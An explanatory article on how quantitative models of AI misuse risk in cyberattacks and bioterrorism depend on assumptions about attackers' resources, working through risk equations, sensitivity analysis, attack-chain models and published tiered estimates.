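# How estimates of AI misuse risk depend on assumptions about attackers' resources

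## How do an attacker's resources enter a risk estimate?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. Analysts build quantitative models to estimate how much harm to expect from misuse, using a method from nuclear power and other high-risk industries. They split a bad event into parts, estimate each part, and combine the estimates. The result is the expected harm, which is the average yearly damage, in deaths or dollars, with each outcome weighted by its probability.

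Such models are new. SaferAI, a research organisation, published a set for cyberattacks in 2025, and GovAI, a non-profit institute, published one for bioterrorism the same year. Data on harm that AI is known to have caused are scarce, so many of the inputs are judgements, each about a particular attacker. A hobbyist and an intelligence agency will probably gain different things from the same AI system, and they differ in how often they attack and how much damage they can do. A modeller therefore has to decide how much money, skill, time and staff the attacker has before estimating anything else.

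### The risk equation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build each misuse scenario from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does. Each scenario has one kind of attacker. To cover several kinds, one adds them up:

expected harm = sum over tiers of (attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success)

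In symbols, H = Σ Nᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ × Dᵢ, where i runs over the attacker tiers (classes of attackers with similar money, skill, time and staff).

Murray and colleagues keep the first two factors separate, rather than merging them into a single count of attacks per year, because AI may change them for different reasons. A bigger incentive draws in new attackers, while faster work lets existing ones attack more often. The number of attackers is itself the product of the number of people in the tier who could attack and the intent rate, which is the fraction of them who would try in a given year. Righetti (2025) includes this fraction explicitly in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and calls it the radicalization rate.

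If an attack needs equipment that most people cannot afford, N excludes those people. Attackers who can afford it can use additional money to make more attempts, get better tools (a higher p) or reach a richer target (a higher D). Skill mostly affects p, but some attacks are so demanding that it also limits N. Extra staff let a group run several operations at once, fill gaps in any one member's expertise, and exploit a break-in more fully.

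An attacker with six free months can make six quick attempts or one careful one, so the modeller has to choose whether extra time raises the number of attempts (a) or the chance that each one succeeds (p). Righetti includes persistence in the success rate.

A risk estimate can count the same resource twice. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) face this problem in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* when they model preparation, the stage at which an attacker studies the target and acquires tools. In some of their scenarios, they treat this stage as certain to succeed and count its effects in two other factors. Complete failure at preparation lowers the number of attempts, because the attacker never launches the attack. If the attacker prepares badly but still launches it, the later steps are less likely to succeed.

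Skill similarly affects several parts of p at once. When an attack needs every one of several steps to work, p is the product of the steps' probabilities. If an attacker has a 60% chance of success at each of five steps, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time. A more skilled attacker with a 70% chance at each step succeeds 16.8% of the time, more than twice as often, although each step's probability is only a sixth higher. A modeller who estimates each step separately and forgets that all five depend on the same person's skill will miss this. The SaferAI method accounts for it by treating skill as a shared cause of several steps.

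### Baseline risk, uplift and marginal risk

A modeller isolates AI's contribution by filling in the equation twice, once assuming attackers have no useful help from AI and once assuming they do. The first calculation gives the baseline risk, which is the expected harm without that help. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's success, number of attempts or damage that is due to AI. Marginal risk is the expected harm with AI minus the baseline risk.

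Murray and colleagues express uplift as ratios in their cyber models. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. Volume uplift is the yearly number of attacks with AI (attackers × attempts per attacker) divided by the number without it. Suppose AI increases the number of attackers by 50%, doubles the attempts each makes, and raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. Volume uplift is then 3 and efficacy uplift is 1.5. If the damage per success stays the same, the tier's expected harm rises 4.5-fold.

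The harm AI adds in a tier of attackers depends on how much harm that tier would cause without AI. If this baseline harm is Bᵢ and AI multiplies it by Uᵢ, the tier's marginal risk is Bᵢ × (Uᵢ − 1). Even a very large uplift ratio adds very little harm if the baseline is negligible. Comparing the uplift ratios of weak and strong attackers therefore doesn't show, by itself, which group accounts for the extra harm.

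Both runs assume idealised attackers. For the baseline, Murray and colleagues rely mostly on data from before attackers widely used AI. For the AI case, they assume that every attacker makes full use of the system and has got past any safeguards. Real attackers would presumably fall short of that, and poorly resourced ones might fall further short. If so, the assumption would inflate the estimated marginal risk, particularly for the weak tiers.

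### RAND's five levels

Cyber modellers have a ready-made set of tiers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, sorts cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The purpose was to work out what security an AI company needs against each kind of thief. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the full definitions, which give each level a comparison team:

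| Level | Comparison team | Time | Budget for the operation | What the team already has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
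| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built over decades |

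The budget grows a millionfold and the staff a thousandfold from the lowest level to the highest. The steps are uneven, with the budget rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. Money, time, staff and skill all rise together, so a modeller who moves an attacker from OC2 to OC3 cannot tell which of them changed the estimate. RAND acknowledges that real attackers vary along all these dimensions and that a single scale is a simplification.

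The simplification fits poorly in two cases. OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but start with access to the organisation. The budgets are also a poor guide to what an attack costs a state. States reuse the tools they build, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing.

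RAND's levels describe operations, while the risk equation uses the number of attackers. A low-priority, untargeted attack by a capable hacker group is an OC2 operation. Murray and colleagues therefore define an OC3 attacker as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. This is workable, but the sum must still include the group's lesser operations. The definitions provide almost nothing else the equation needs. They give no success rates or numbers of attackers, and the only frequency they give is that the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

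Tiers need not follow this scale. Righetti's are educational, and wealth would be another possible dividing line.

### Two tiers, worked through

Suppose there are 100 strong attackers and 100,000 weak ones. Each makes one attempt a year, and every success does the same harm. Strong attackers succeed in 1 of every 10 attempts, and weak ones in 1 of every 20,000.

| | Attackers | Success rate | Expected successes a year | Share of total |
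|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong tier | 100 | 10% | 10 | 67% |
| Weak tier | 100,000 | 0.005% | 5 | 33% |

The last column is the risk share, the fraction of total expected harm that comes from each tier. Here the strong tier accounts for two thirds of the risk. The weak tier has 1,000 times as many attackers, but a strong attacker is 2,000 times as likely to succeed, so the strong tier produces twice as much expected harm.

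If the weak tier's success rate triples to 0.015%, weak attackers produce 15 successes against the strong tier's 10, and their share rises from 33% to 60%. A doubling would have made the tiers equal. The ranking of the tiers therefore depends on the difference between 0.005% and 0.015%, which would be very hard to establish by observation because seeing even a few successes would require tens of thousands of weak attempts.

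### Why risk share and sensitivity are the same number

Elasticity is the percentage change in a model's output for a one percent change in an input. It can be used to find which assumption matters most, and it has a simple form in the risk equation.

Write Hᵢ for the harm from tier i alone, so that Hᵢ = Nᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ × Dᵢ. Raise that tier's success rate by 1% and leave everything else as it was. Because pᵢ multiplies the other three factors, Hᵢ rises by exactly 1%. The other tiers do not move. The total therefore rises by 1% of Hᵢ, and as a percentage of H that is Hᵢ/H. In calculus:

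elasticity of H to pᵢ = (∂H/∂pᵢ) × (pᵢ/H) = (Nᵢ × aᵢ × Dᵢ) × (pᵢ/H) = Hᵢ/H

The right-hand side is the tier's risk share. The same steps work for Nᵢ, aᵢ or Dᵢ, so total harm has the same elasticity with respect to each of a tier's four factors. In the example, a 1% rise in either the weak tier's success rate or its number of attackers raises its successes from 5 to 5.05 and the total from 15 to 15.05, an increase of a third of one percent.

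For small changes, the tier that contributes most to the risk is also the tier whose assumptions matter most. If a few capable groups account for 90% of the harm, a 1% error in the weak tier's numbers changes the total by only 0.1%.

The result also applies to resources. If 1% more time raises a tier's attempts by 0.4% and its success rate by 0.6%, the tier's harm rises by about 1%, and total harm rises by about 1% times the tier's share of that total. In general, the percentage change in total harm is about the sum of the resource's percentage effects on the four factors, multiplied by the tier's share. A resource that affects several factors can easily have a larger elasticity than any single factor.

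Factors can also affect each other. Murray and colleagues expect more people to attack when success is more likely, but note that their method does not yet measure this link. If a 1% rise in the success rate led to 0.5% more attackers, the estimate's elasticity to the success rate would be about one and a half times the risk share.

Elasticity describes only small changes, because large ones alter each tier's share of the total. After the tripling, the weak tier's share is 60%, so a further 1% change there moves the total by 0.6%, up from 0.33% before. Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, so the strong tier's 10% success rate can grow tenfold at most, while the weak tier's 0.005% can grow 20,000-fold. Finally, elasticity compares equal percentage changes, but the real uncertainties may be far from equal. If the modeller knows the strong tier's success rate to within a fifth, its successes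 lie between 8 and 12. If the weak tier's rate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, its successes lie between 0.5 and 50, so it causes most of the uncertainty despite its smaller share.

### Testing the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. It is used to find which inputs are responsible for the uncertainty in the output. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain the output is.

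The most common version of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. The modeller sets every input to its best guess, moves one to its lowest and highest plausible values, records the results, and resets it before moving to the next. The results are easy to interpret because any change must come from the input that moved. But the method cannot detect interactions, where changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, a review of investment models, point out that this limitation matters even for a formula as simple as quantity times price. It also applies to the risk equation, which multiplies four terms and adds the products over tiers.

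The two-tier example shows how testing one assumption at a time can mislead. Suppose the number of weak attackers and their success rate could each be 50% higher than the best guess. Raising either one alone gives the weak tier 7.5 successes, still fewer than the strong tier's 10, so the strong tier's lead would look safe in a one-at-a-time test. Raising both gives the weak tier 11.25 successes, which puts it ahead of the strong tier.

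Interactions of this kind also occur in models that are not simple products. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables feeding into it. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a small medical example, in which the probability of a disease rises steeply when the probabilities of two positive tests increase together.

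Changing one input at a time explores a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, this method leaves more than 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. They consider it perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear.

Joint variation changes several inputs at once. The simplest version varies two inputs at a time and fills in a grid of results, but two tiers with four factors each make 28 pairs, and five tiers make 190. A modeller can instead write a few scenarios that each change many inputs, but Kozlova and Yeomans observe that it is then unclear which input caused the difference.

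In a Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller gives every input a probability distribution. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of totals. To turn this into a sensitivity analysis, the modeller has to trace the spread back to the inputs, for example by estimating how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if one input were fixed at its true value. Unlike elasticity, this measure accounts for how uncertain each input is.

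Simulation can also change which tier appears to account for most of the expected harm. If the strong tier stays at 10 successes and the weak tier's success rate is equally likely to be 0.0005%, 0.005% or 0.05%, the weak tier produces 0.5, 5 or 50 successes. The strong tier is ahead in two of the three cases, but the weak tier averages 18.5 successes and so accounts for 65% of the expected harm, compared with 33% when the modeller uses only the middle value. The weak tier also accounts for all of the variance. Two modellers with the same best guesses can therefore disagree about which attackers matter most because one multiplied best guesses and the other averaged over the range.

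### Where the ranges come from

Most of these inputs can't be looked up in a table of statistics, so modellers turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from experts. Murray and colleagues use a form of Delphi study, which is an elicitation done in rounds. Experts first make estimates alone, then meet to discuss the group's results, then revise their estimates, and the modellers combine the revised figures. For each input, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for all four is meant to curb overconfidence.

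The attacker's resources are part of the question experts are asked. An expert might be asked how likely a cybercrime group is to develop a certain kind of malware, given full access to an AI system that can solve coding tasks up to a stated difficulty. Experts may interpret "a cybercrime group" differently, and one who pictures thirty professionals will give a higher figure than one who pictures five. Murray and colleagues, who split an attack into narrow steps, warn of a related problem. Experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out the attack, and the combined estimate may then describe no coherent attack.

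The ranges express how unsure an expert is about the average value of an input, but not how widely individual attacks vary around that average. Murray and colleagues expect this omission to understate the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage. A single risk model can also take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the team used a language model to simulate the experts for most of its cyber scenarios.

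## Do a few strong attackers or many weak ones dominate in theory?

In the two-tier example, strong attackers accounted for two thirds of the risk, but slightly different numbers would have reversed the result. A more general answer needs assumptions about how ability varies across all attackers and how it affects success. Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) uses such assumptions to model whether the greater danger of biological attack comes from the many people with few resources or the handful with a great deal. The same mathematics applies to any attack that takes several steps.

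### The risk chain model

Sandberg and Nelson treat an attack as a chain of steps from an actor's intent to a biological event, and the actor must complete every step. Each actor has a level of power, which can be read as a single number combining money, skill, time and staff.

They assume that power follows a power law, so whenever power rises by a given factor, the number of actors falls by a fixed factor. If there are 100 times fewer actors at ten times the power, there are 10,000 times fewer at a hundred times the power. Very powerful actors are rare under this assumption, but not as rare as they would be if power were distributed like height.

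An actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). It is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs through the middle of the range, and levels off near 100%. Extra power therefore adds little for an actor who is already likely to pass.

The steps are also independent. For an actor of a given power, passing one step does not change the chance of passing the next. If there are n equally difficult steps and the actor passes each with probability s, the whole attack therefore succeeds with probability sⁿ. (Sandberg and Nelson write N for the number of steps, but the risk equation already uses that letter for attackers.)

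With these assumptions, Sandberg and Nelson find that the perpetrator of a biological event would probably be highly powered, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. If an attack needs fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits actors the most.

These findings concern who probably caused an event, given that one happened. They show who causes the most harm only if every successful attack does the same damage. If stronger attackers do more damage per success, as seems likely, their share of the harm will be larger than their share of the events.

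### When strong attackers dominate

A simplified version of the model, with round numbers that are not Sandberg and Nelson's own, makes it easier to see why the number of steps matters so much. Sort attackers into tiers, each with ten times the power of the one below. Let the number of attackers in the tier with power x be proportional to x^(−α), so that a larger α means strong attackers are scarcer. If each attacker makes one attempt, the successes from that tier are

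successes(x) ∝ x^(−α) × s(x)ⁿ

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the logarithm of power gives

d ln(successes) / d ln(x) = n × ε(x) − α

where ε(x) is the elasticity of s, the chance of passing one step, to power. Moving up to attackers with 1% more power cuts their number by about α% and raises their chance of completing the chain by about nε%. Stronger attackers are therefore the likelier perpetrators wherever n × ε is greater than α.

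If α is 2 and ε is 0.5, the crossover is at 2 / 0.5 = 4 steps. A tier with ten times the power has a hundredth as many attackers, and each of them is √10, or about 3.16, times as likely to pass a step. Over four steps, each is therefore 100 times as likely to succeed, which exactly offsets their smaller number.

The table below applies these values to three tiers: 1,000,000 weak attackers with a 5% chance at each step, 10,000 middling ones with a 15.8% chance, and 100 strong ones with a 50% chance.

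| Steps | Weak tier's successes | Middle tier's successes | Strong tier's successes | Weak tier's share | Strong tier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 125 | 40 | 12.5 | 71% | 7% |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 7% | 71% |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 1% | 90% |

Increasing the number of steps from four to six raises the strong tier's share of successes from a third to nine tenths. The total number of successes falls from about 2,800 with two steps to fewer than two with six. In this model, shortening the chain greatly increases the number of successful attacks and raises weak attackers' share of them.

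The α in this condition is the exponent for the number of attackers per tier. It is easily confused with the exponent statisticians usually quote, for the number of attackers per unit of power, which is larger by exactly one because higher tiers cover a wider range of power. A modeller who finds a published per-unit exponent of 2 should therefore use α = 1 for tenfold tiers. With ε still at 0.5, the balance then tips at two steps, instead of the four that result from using 2 by mistake.

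### Why the likeliest attacker may not be the strongest

The elasticity cannot stay at 0.5 as power grows, because nobody passes a step more than 100% of the time. On a sigmoid, it must eventually fall towards zero. A simple example is s(x) = x / (1 + x), where s is the chance of passing a step and x is the attacker's power, scaled so that an attacker with x = 1 passes half the time. This curve is S-shaped when power is on a logarithmic scale. Its elasticity is 1 − s, which is nearly 1 for attackers who almost always fail, 0.5 for those who pass half the time, and nearly 0 for those who almost always pass.

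The condition for stronger attackers to dominate becomes n × (1 − s) > α, and successes peak among attackers for whom s = 1 − α/n. If α is 2, the most likely perpetrator passes each step 50% of the time in a four-step chain and 80% of the time in a ten-step chain. At the same α, a chain of two steps or fewer has no such peak, and the weakest attackers dominate.

On these assumptions, a ten-step attack is most likely to come from someone with only four times the power needed for an even chance at each step, so a "highly powered" attacker need not be the most powerful actor in the world. Once attackers are competent at every step, more power barely improves their chances of success, but attackers with more power are increasingly rare.

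Some sigmoids, including a standard logistic curve plotted against power itself, give even an attacker with no power a small fixed chance of success at each step. The elasticity is then close to zero for the weakest attackers, and if the power law extends to low enough levels of power, they can dominate no matter how many steps there are. The modeller therefore has to choose a minimum power for the population of attackers, and whether weak or strong attackers dominate may depend on that choice.

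### What AI does to the chain

If AI removes a step, a tier's successes rise by a factor of 1/s, where s is its former chance of passing that step. Weak attackers gain most because the step stopped a larger fraction of them. In the table, going from five steps to four multiplies the weak tier's successes by 20 and the strong tier's by only 2, and the weak tier's share rises from 7% to 33%.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) compares a biological attack chain with and without AI. It gives both versions the same steps because Walsh judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary. That judgement dates from June 2024 and needs revisiting, because AI has advanced a great deal since then.

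AI could instead make every step somewhat easier. Walsh illustrates this with data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people did five written planning tasks that roughly matched the steps in Walsh's chain. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. Biosecurity experts then scored the accuracy of their answers from 0 to 10. Walsh used the scores as stand-ins for the probability of passing each step in a Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs. Walsh assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, which put expected deaths at 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

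The probability of success therefore rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, or 3.4-fold. If all five steps had improved equally, each would have had to become only about 28% more likely to succeed. The exercise is useful for showing how these improvements compound, but its death figures are notional, because writing an accurate plan differs from carrying one out and OpenAI's own analysis found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

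Making every step easier raises the total number of successes, but the effect on each tier's share depends on how much each tier benefits. If AI made every attacker 28% more likely to pass each of five steps, every tier's successes would rise 3.4-fold and the shares would not change. In practice, attackers whose chance of passing a step is already close to 100% could not gain that much, so the weak tier's share would probably grow a little.

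AI might also have the same effect as doubling every attacker's resources. On the sigmoid above, an attacker who used to pass a step 1% of the time would now pass it almost 2% of the time, while one who used to pass 91% of the time would rise only to 95%. The most likely perpetrator would have half as many resources as before. With α at 2, the number of successful attacks would rise about fourfold, because four times as many people could reach each level of performance.

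A bigger shift happens if AI flattens the curve, making success depend less on the attacker's own power. If, in the five-step row of the table, AI doubles the weak tier's chance at each step to 10%, raises the middle tier's to 22%, and leaves the strong tier's at 50%, the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Over five steps that comes to 1.75, which is below the α of 2, so the weak tier should now have the most successes. It has 10 out of about 18, and its share rises from 7% to 55%. The reverse would happen if only skilled attackers could get much out of the AI.

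### Steps that are not the bottleneck

When steps differ in difficulty, the n × ε in the condition becomes the sum of the individual steps' elasticities. A step that nearly everyone passes adds almost nothing to this sum, so a five-step chain with four such steps behaves like a one-step chain.

This limits how much AI can raise an attacker's chance of success by helping with the easy steps. Suppose an attacker passes each of four steps 95% of the time and a fifth 0.1% of the time. Making the four easy steps certain raises the chance of completing all five by only 23%, whereas doubling the chance of passing the fifth step doubles the overall chance.

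But easier steps can matter too. If the attacker has only a 30% chance of passing each of the other four steps, making those steps certain raises the overall chance of success more than 120-fold, even though the hardest step is unchanged. In a chain of independent steps, a 1% relative improvement in any step raises the overall chance by 1%. The hardest step stands out because it has the most room to improve. So unless the other steps are already fairly easy, Sandberg and Nelson's finding about the hardest step isn't a good guide to what AI can change.

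The first version of Walsh's paper, from January 2024, gave notional ratings of the chance of success at each step of a biological attack. It rated the chance as high for forming the intent, making a plan and obtaining biological data, low for creating and testing a pathogen, and medium for dispersing it. Walsh concluded that AI's effect on creating, testing and dispersing would probably matter more than its effect on the earlier steps. If the ratings are about right, an AI system that only improves planning adds little to the risk.

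### Montague's reply

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is so hard that weak attackers can't produce a catastrophe. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who argued, in Montague's summary, that disgruntled graduate students and amateur biologists each pose a very small threat but together make up most of the danger.

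The main result in Sandberg and Nelson's abstract is nearly the opposite of Montague's summary: the likely perpetrator is highly powered, even though weak actors are more numerous. The summary fits only their further finding about what can happen as steps disappear. Montague thanks both of them for critiquing earlier versions of the theory, so the summary may reflect a wider worry about biotechnology becoming easier. Either way, Montague's conclusion is closer to theirs than Montague suggests.

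The argument concerns biological agents capable of a global catastrophe. Montague holds that such an agent must spread by itself over large areas and must be new to the defenders, who would otherwise know how to respond. How far an organism spreads depends mostly on its hosts and surroundings. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 25 genes, for example, while its human hosts have about 27,000, and human behaviour also affects how it spreads. According to Montague, nobody can predict a new agent's spread from its design alone, so a developer would have to test it under realistic conditions.

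Montague calls this spread testing and considers it tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. It is slow and expensive, and a developer would have to repeat it after every design change. Skipping it would most likely produce something that did not spread or was not really new. Lone individuals and very small groups lack the resources for it, and accidental development is very unlikely because it would take many deliberate rounds. States mostly avoid biological weapons because they have easier ways to make war. This leaves ideologically motivated organisations that can pool many members' resources. Montague's examples are Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and the Rajneesh commune in Oregon.

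A very hard step is not enough to satisfy the dominance condition. If a step is equally hard for everyone, its elasticity to power is zero, and it reduces all attacks without changing who carries them out. Montague's argument requires resources to make a large difference at that step. The cost argument supports this, because an attacker who can't pay for repeated rounds of testing has almost no chance, while one who can has at least some. Around that threshold, the chance of success rises very steeply with power, so a single step could outweigh the scarcity of strong attackers.

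It is harder to judge whether the threshold is as high as Montague thinks. The estimate of how much harder it is to test spread is based on a general argument about ecosystems, not measurements. The argument also leaves out attacks with known pathogens, which Montague accepts are dangerous but expects to do less damage because defenders understand them. Weak attackers could still account for most of these attacks. Farms are another possible exception, because their uniform, controlled conditions may make spread much easier to predict.

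Montague thinks AI does not ease the bottleneck, because the obstacle is missing real-world data, which more computing power can't supply. That is a reasonable objection to the idea of designing an agent entirely by computer, but it is weaker against the possibility that AI reduces the number of rounds of testing. Walsh identifies fewer rounds of designing, building and testing as one way AI could save biological engineers time and money, although in 2024 there was too little published evidence to say how many rounds it saves. One machine-learning method improved results nearly 29-fold over a traditional method, but it took more than a year to develop and gave no improvement on a second, very similar task. If AI did make repeated testing much cheaper, the threshold would fall and weaker groups could get past it.

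A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, places most of the risk with relatively poorly resourced people and groups, many of whom would want to cause a catastrophe if the means became widely available. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism so far mostly to technological limitations. This view is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which weak attackers dominate once enough barriers fall. The post differs from Montague on whether the main barrier can fall, and the model can't settle that.

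### How well the assumptions hold

Nobody has measured the power of would-be attackers, so the power law is a guess. Other distributions with a long tail can look like a power law over a limited range. Under a lognormal distribution, for instance, attackers become scarce at an accelerating rate as their power increases. If the strong tier in the six-step example had 1 attacker instead of 100 and everything else stayed the same, the middle tier would account for 83% of successes, and the weak and strong tiers for about 8% each. With a power law and a constant elasticity, the largest share of successes always comes from one end of the range, whereas with a lognormal it can come from the middle.

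The exponent also has to describe only people who would attack. If the intent rate falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in power, α rises from 2 to 3, and the balance between a few strong attackers and many weak ones tips at six steps instead of four. Montague's point about states avoiding biological weapons suggests that intent may well fall among the most powerful actors.

Ranking attackers on a single scale of power is also a simplification. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that attackers face different kinds of constraints, such as money, time, equipment and practical know-how. Even with perfect knowledge, only a state or something like one could build a nuclear weapon, while one person could exploit a flaw in banking software. An attacker with plenty of money but no laboratory experience has no obvious place on a single scale, and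 AI might ease one of these constraints but not the others.

Assuming that the steps are independent probably makes the chain look harder than it is. If the same equipment or security check decides two steps, an attacker who passes one will usually pass the other. If the six steps in the table were three pairs that always succeeded or failed together, the chain would behave as if it had three steps, and the weak tier's share would be 71% instead of 1%. Differences in skill between attackers of equal power would also make success on one step correlate with success on the others.

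The number of steps depends partly on how the modeller describes the attack. Walsh's chain had six steps in January 2024 and five in June. If a modeller keeps the elasticity per step at 0.5, dropping that one step cuts the strong tier's share from 90% to 71%, although nothing about real attacks has changed. It is safer to estimate how much the success of the whole attack rises with power and compare that figure with α.

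There have been too few biological attacks to estimate either α or the elasticity per step. Walsh cites three well-known non-state cases, from 1984, 1993 and 2001, and at least one of them failed. If α could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and the elasticity per step between 0.3 and 0.7, the balance could shift from many weak attackers to a few strong ones anywhere from about two steps to about eight. Both of Walsh's chains fall within that range.

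## Which attackers carry the risk in a worked biological model?

Righetti divides potential bioterrorists into three tiers and estimates each tier's size, intent and success rates directly, instead of using Sandberg and Nelson's power law. Readers can calculate from these estimates which tier accounts for most of the risk, and how that changes if AI helps attackers.

The model covers only attacks in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes a contagious virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The attackers may share the ideology of a terrorist organisation, but no organisation or state directs them.

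### Six factors and three tiers

Righetti multiplies six factors for each tier and adds up the results:

expected deaths a year = people in the tier × laboratory success × operational success × intent rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

This is the risk equation with some terms split and each attacker making one attempt a year. The two success rates and the chance of an epidemic together make up the probability of success.

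The tiers are people with a PhD in laboratory ("wet lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject (science, technology, engineering or mathematics), and everyone else, counting only those who could afford the equipment. These are the baseline values, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| Factor | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
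| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.1% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 67% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Intent rate, per million people a year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | same | same |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | same | same |

Laboratory success is the fraction of people in a tier who could make a known virus before giving up, assuming a working laboratory and no police interference. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about it. Some thought that even a PhD biologist would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. In an earlier assessment, twelve experts put the chance of success at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices. A larger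 survey implied about 11% for people with PhDs and 1% for people with STEM bachelor's degrees.

Operational success is the chance that someone who can do the laboratory work also manages the rest of the attack, such as obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. Righetti put this at about 20% for novices in general, then raised it because people who get through the laboratory stage are probably more able or more determined than others in their tier. This adjustment partly addresses the problem of treating steps as independent.

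The intent rate has some of the weakest evidence. Righetti estimated it from comparable events. The rate based on past chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism was about 0.01 attempts per million STEM bachelors a year, and the rate based on assassination attempts on US presidents was about 0.1. The model uses 0.03, which is between the two. Righetti gives PhDs a rate ten times higher, on the grounds that they are more aware of the option and more likely to try something they could do.

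The chance of an epidemic is the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then takes off. The result is 16%, rounded up to about 20% in the model. The death toll is based on past natural epidemics. The epidemic chance and the death toll are the same for every tier of attacker, so they change the total risk but not any tier's share of it.

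### The "AI Lab and Ops Coach" scenario

Righetti's main scenario assumes that future AI systems have no safeguards and pass two tests. The laboratory test is a randomised trial in which AI raises the share of people with STEM bachelor's degrees who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points over three months. In the operational test, people with STEM bachelor's degrees use AI to write attack plans, which a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams of three people with only the internet scored 3.5.

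The chance of laboratory success then rises from 1% to 11% for STEM bachelors, from 20% to 40% for PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for others. Only the figure for STEM bachelors comes from the definition of the test. Righetti doubles the figure for PhDs because he judges that an AI system able to teach novices would probably help experts too, though by a smaller factor. He also doubles the intent rates of the two lower tiers, to 0.06 and 0.02 per million, because more people might try if they knew AI had improved their chances.

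The operational success rate does not change in this scenario, even though its name includes "Ops Coach". AI would make the operational steps easier, but it would also bring less capable people through the laboratory stage, and Righetti assumes that these effects roughly cancel. AI that helped only with laboratory work would presumably lower the operational success rate among the people it helped.

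A Monte Carlo simulation gives these results:

| Result | Baseline | AI Lab and Ops Coach |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make and release a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable are in tiers with low intent rates. Eleven outside reviewers gave broadly similar and equally uncertain estimates.

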